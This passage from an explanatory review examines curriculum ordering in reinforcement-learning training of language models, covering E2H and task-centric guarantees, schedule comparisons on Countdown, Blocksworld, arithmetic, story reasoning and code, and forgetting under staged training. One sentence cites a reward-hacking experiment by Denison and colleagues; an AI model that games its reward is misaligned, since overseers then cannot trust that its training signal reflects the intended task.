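The program then responds to the new success rates by raising the share of easy problems to 38% and lowering the share of medium ones to 57%. Reversing the trade would now gain 15 points on the easy problems and lose 10 on the medium ones, which cancel out at these shares. Training on this mix therefore doesn't reward reversing the trade, although doing so would improve performance on the target mix. A final stage of training on the target mix would reward it.

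The reweighting does harm here because the model cannot improve on medium problems without getting worse at easy ones. The earlier agent faced a similar tradeoff because it had to choose one action for both near and far starts.

### The E2H guarantee

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, introduce a method called E2H Reasoner, which gradually shifts training from easy problems to hard ones. They also prove a guarantee for a simplified learner that goes through K stages. In each stage, it repeatedly estimates the Q-values of its current policy and then improves the policy. The gap between its final Q-values and the optimal ones for the last stage is at most

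Σ [γᵀηₖ + 2γ(1 − γᵀ)δₖ / (1 − γ)² + 2γ / (β(1 − γ)²)] + Σ ‖Q\*_K − Q\*ₖ‖

The first sum covers all the stages, and the second covers all but the last. T is the number of policy updates per stage, ηₖ is the policy's shortfall in stage k, δₖ is the largest error in its estimated Q-values, and β controls the step size. More updates shrink the ηₖ term, and larger steps shrink the β term.

The proof assumes that the Q-value errors are bounded in every state and that each policy update is nearly the best one given the estimates. It also assumes limits on how far the states seen in training differ from those of the task and how far the optimal Q-values drift between stages.

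Training does not reduce the second sum. If three early stages differ from the last by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound stays above 0.6 even if the learner solves the last stage perfectly. But when the stages differ only in which problems they contain, this sum is zero, because the state includes the text of the problem and the optimal Q-values for that state are the same in every stage.

The difficulty is then that δₖ must be small in every state, including states from problems that the current stage has dropped. A network that forgets its early problems has large errors in those states, so the theorem does not rule out forgetting. With γ = 0.9, even an error of 0.01 can add as much as 1.8 per stage, more than the whole range of a 0-or-1 reward. GRPO also doesn't estimate Q-values, so the theorem describes a different algorithm from the one in the experiments.

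Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training on the final task alone. Whether it does depends on m, the number of samples direct training needs divided by the number the curriculum's last stage needs. In their three-stage example, m is 1.8. By their formula, the stages together need 1.77 times as many samples as the last one, so the curriculum needs slightly fewer than direct training. With m = 1.7, it would need more. The theorem assumes a value for m and does not derive it. It also omits the obvious alternative of mixing all the levels from the start.

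*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a curriculum with uniform mixing, using the same number of questions for both. The learner trains to imitate its own correct answers. The curriculum has the better guarantee when the levels differ moderately in difficulty, there are enough questions and the initial model is good enough. However, both guarantees are lower bounds on success, so the better guarantee does not prove that the curriculum performs better.

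Liu and colleagues also assume that the ratio of success rates on neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits, whatever the model learns. Suppose the success rate on easy problems is always between 1.5 and 2 times the rate on hard ones. A model that reaches 80% on easy problems must then solve at least 40% of the hard ones, and it can't forget how to solve easy problems while it still solves hard ones. The assumption therefore excludes the main risk of training in stages.

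Parashar and colleagues found that the choice of schedule matters a great deal. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and a set of mathematics problems. The "moving window" schedules sample problems from a bell-shaped distribution that shifts from the easiest level to the hardest. The table gives success rates on hard problems.

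| Schedule | Countdown | Blocksworld | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing | 18.1% | 26.3% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 31.5% | 5.8% | 46.7% |
| Moving window, wide and early | 18.9% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Moving window, intermediate | 41.0% | 10.5% | 48.7% |
| Moving window, narrow and late | 17.1% | 2.0% | 46.7% |
| Gradual shift with no settings to tune | 15.8% | 0.0% | 47.6% |

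On Blocksworld, the schedule that worked best for Countdown did less than half as well as uniform mixing. In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues use the best of the three window settings for each task, which favours their method. Some of the differences may also be noise, since uniform mixing scored 21.1% on hard Blocksworld problems in another of their comparisons.

Training on one level at a time also caused forgetting. The model trained this way solved 58% of the easiest Countdown problems, compared with 96% after uniform mixing. It solved 86% of the problems one level up, so its results did not meet the requirement in Liu and colleagues' theory that success rates fall as difficulty rises.

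### Five orderings, one result

To isolate the effect of order, a study has to compare a curriculum with the same problems in random order. The reward-hacking experiment of Denison and colleagues lacked this control. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) included it for six models with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters. The three problem sets covered chains of arithmetic, adding up lists of quantities, and puzzles about who is lying. The models trained on easier levels, and the tests included harder ones.

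Mordig and colleagues compared uniform mixing with four other orderings, giving each the same number of updates. Two used one difficulty level at a time, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The other two started with the easiest or hardest level and added levels until they reached the full mix.

No ordering had a consistent advantage. These are the success rates of a model with one billion parameters on the arithmetic chains, where the curriculum used one level at a time:

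| Steps in the problem | Before training | Uniform mixing | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 (hardest in training) | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 11 to 18 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The last row covers about 1,000 test problems, so each of its figures has a standard error of about 0.014 from the choice of problems alone, which is larger than a difference of 0.01. The results were similar for supervised training and for PPO. Mordig and colleagues did not test whether some orderings learn faster, or whether schedules that adapt to the model's performance would do better.

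### When stages made the model worse

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The researchers trained a model with only 107 million parameters from scratch on generated stories about people and objects. In some problems, the model had to work out who owned an object after a series of events (deduction) or find a missing event (abduction). In others, it had to infer rules about family relations or draw analogies between them. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was also correct.

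The problems varied in depth (the number of events to follow) and complexity (the amount of distracting material). After pretraining on shallow, simple stories, the model trained with GRPO on 220,000 problems. One version of this training mixed all levels uniformly, another went from easy to hard in three stages, and a third used more, narrower stages. Uniform mixing did best, followed by the three-stage version. The table shows uniform mixing's lead over the three-stage version, in percentage points, when the model had one attempt at each problem.

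| Type of problem | Stages by complexity | Stages by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | +4.9 | +7.5 |
| Abduction | +5.3 | +10.1 |
| Family rules | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Analogy | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| All | +3.7 | +6.1 |

The loss occurred only in deduction and abduction. Depth and complexity matter less for the other two types of reasoning, so their stages differed less from one another.

Zhu and colleagues also reversed the order. Training from easy to hard left the model better at hard problems, while the reverse left it better at easy ones, and neither matched uniform mixing overall. They attribute this to the model forgetting earlier stages, so that the most recent stage has the most influence. When they replayed problems from earlier stages as 20% of the training data, the model improved mainly on the easier levels. They trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the differences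 would vary between runs.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The staged training of Zhu and colleagues ended on the hardest problems, with no final stage covering the full range of difficulty in the tests. Uniform mixing kept the training distribution closer to the test distribution throughout, so the comparison measures the effect of that final mismatch as well as the effect of order.

But leaving out overlap between levels doesn't always do harm. The easy-to-hard curriculum of Mordig and colleagues also had no overlap and ended on its hardest level, yet the model still solved 98% of one-step problems, which it had last practised at the start. Their orderings with and without overlap performed similarly, so overlap alone cannot explain the disagreement.

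One possible reason for the lack of forgetting is that a five-step problem contains simpler steps, so training on later levels also practices the skills from earlier ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the deeper stories used by Zhu and colleagues also require the model to follow each event in turn, yet their curriculum did worst when the stages were ordered by depth.

Model size and pretraining may matter more. The smallest model in Mordig and colleagues' study was more than five times as large as Zhu and colleagues' model and had been pretrained on a wide range of text. Zhu and colleagues' model was trained only on the generated stories, and its skills were fragile. In several versions of the training, it became worse at abduction on levels the training did not cover.

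The studies also differed in the amount of training. By the settings that Mordig and colleagues report, each arithmetic run used about 49,000 problems, less than a quarter of the number in the other study, so there was less opportunity to overwrite earlier skills. But the small model had not finished learning, since doubling its training to 440,000 problems still helped. Zhu and colleagues argue that readjusting to each new stage uses up part of a limited amount of training. They compared curricula with uniform mixing at only one model size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the other effects.

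### Reversed order in code generation

A third study found problems with both uniform mixing and the usual order. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with three runs per schedule. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the model maximised the plain average reward over its training mix.

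Under uniform mixing, the easy problems dominated learning. If every problem was equally likely to come up, this is partly because the set contained 10,000 easy problems, 5,268 medium ones and 2,220 hard ones. Going from easy to hard gave faster learning and better results on easy test problems, but weaker results on harder ones. A schedule that began with medium problems, then moved to easier ones, did better on medium test problems but gained little on hard ones.

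The easy-to-hard result is the opposite of what a recency effect would produce, since the last quarter of that training used only hard problems. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that early practice on easy problems makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves it less able to explore later. GRPO may add to this because it compares answers to the same problem and produces no gradient when all of them are wrong. Sancaktar and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, so a model that solves a hard problem 2% of the time would get all eight wrong in 85% of groups. Most of the last stage could then neither teach hard problems nor overwrite easier skills.

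Starting with the hard problems didn't solve this. Learning was slightly slower than when starting with medium-difficulty problems, and the results varied much more between runs because they depended on a few lucky early successes.

The schedule that began with medium problems showed some effect of recency. After it moved to easier problems, performance on medium and hard tests levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. This schedule also left out the hard problems and used a different set of easier ones from the easy-to-hard schedule, so its advantage may come from the choice of problems rather than their order. In a separate experiment, training on medium problems alone did as well as or better than training on easy ones. Sancaktar and colleagues leave open whether the reversed schedule improves on training with medium problems alone.
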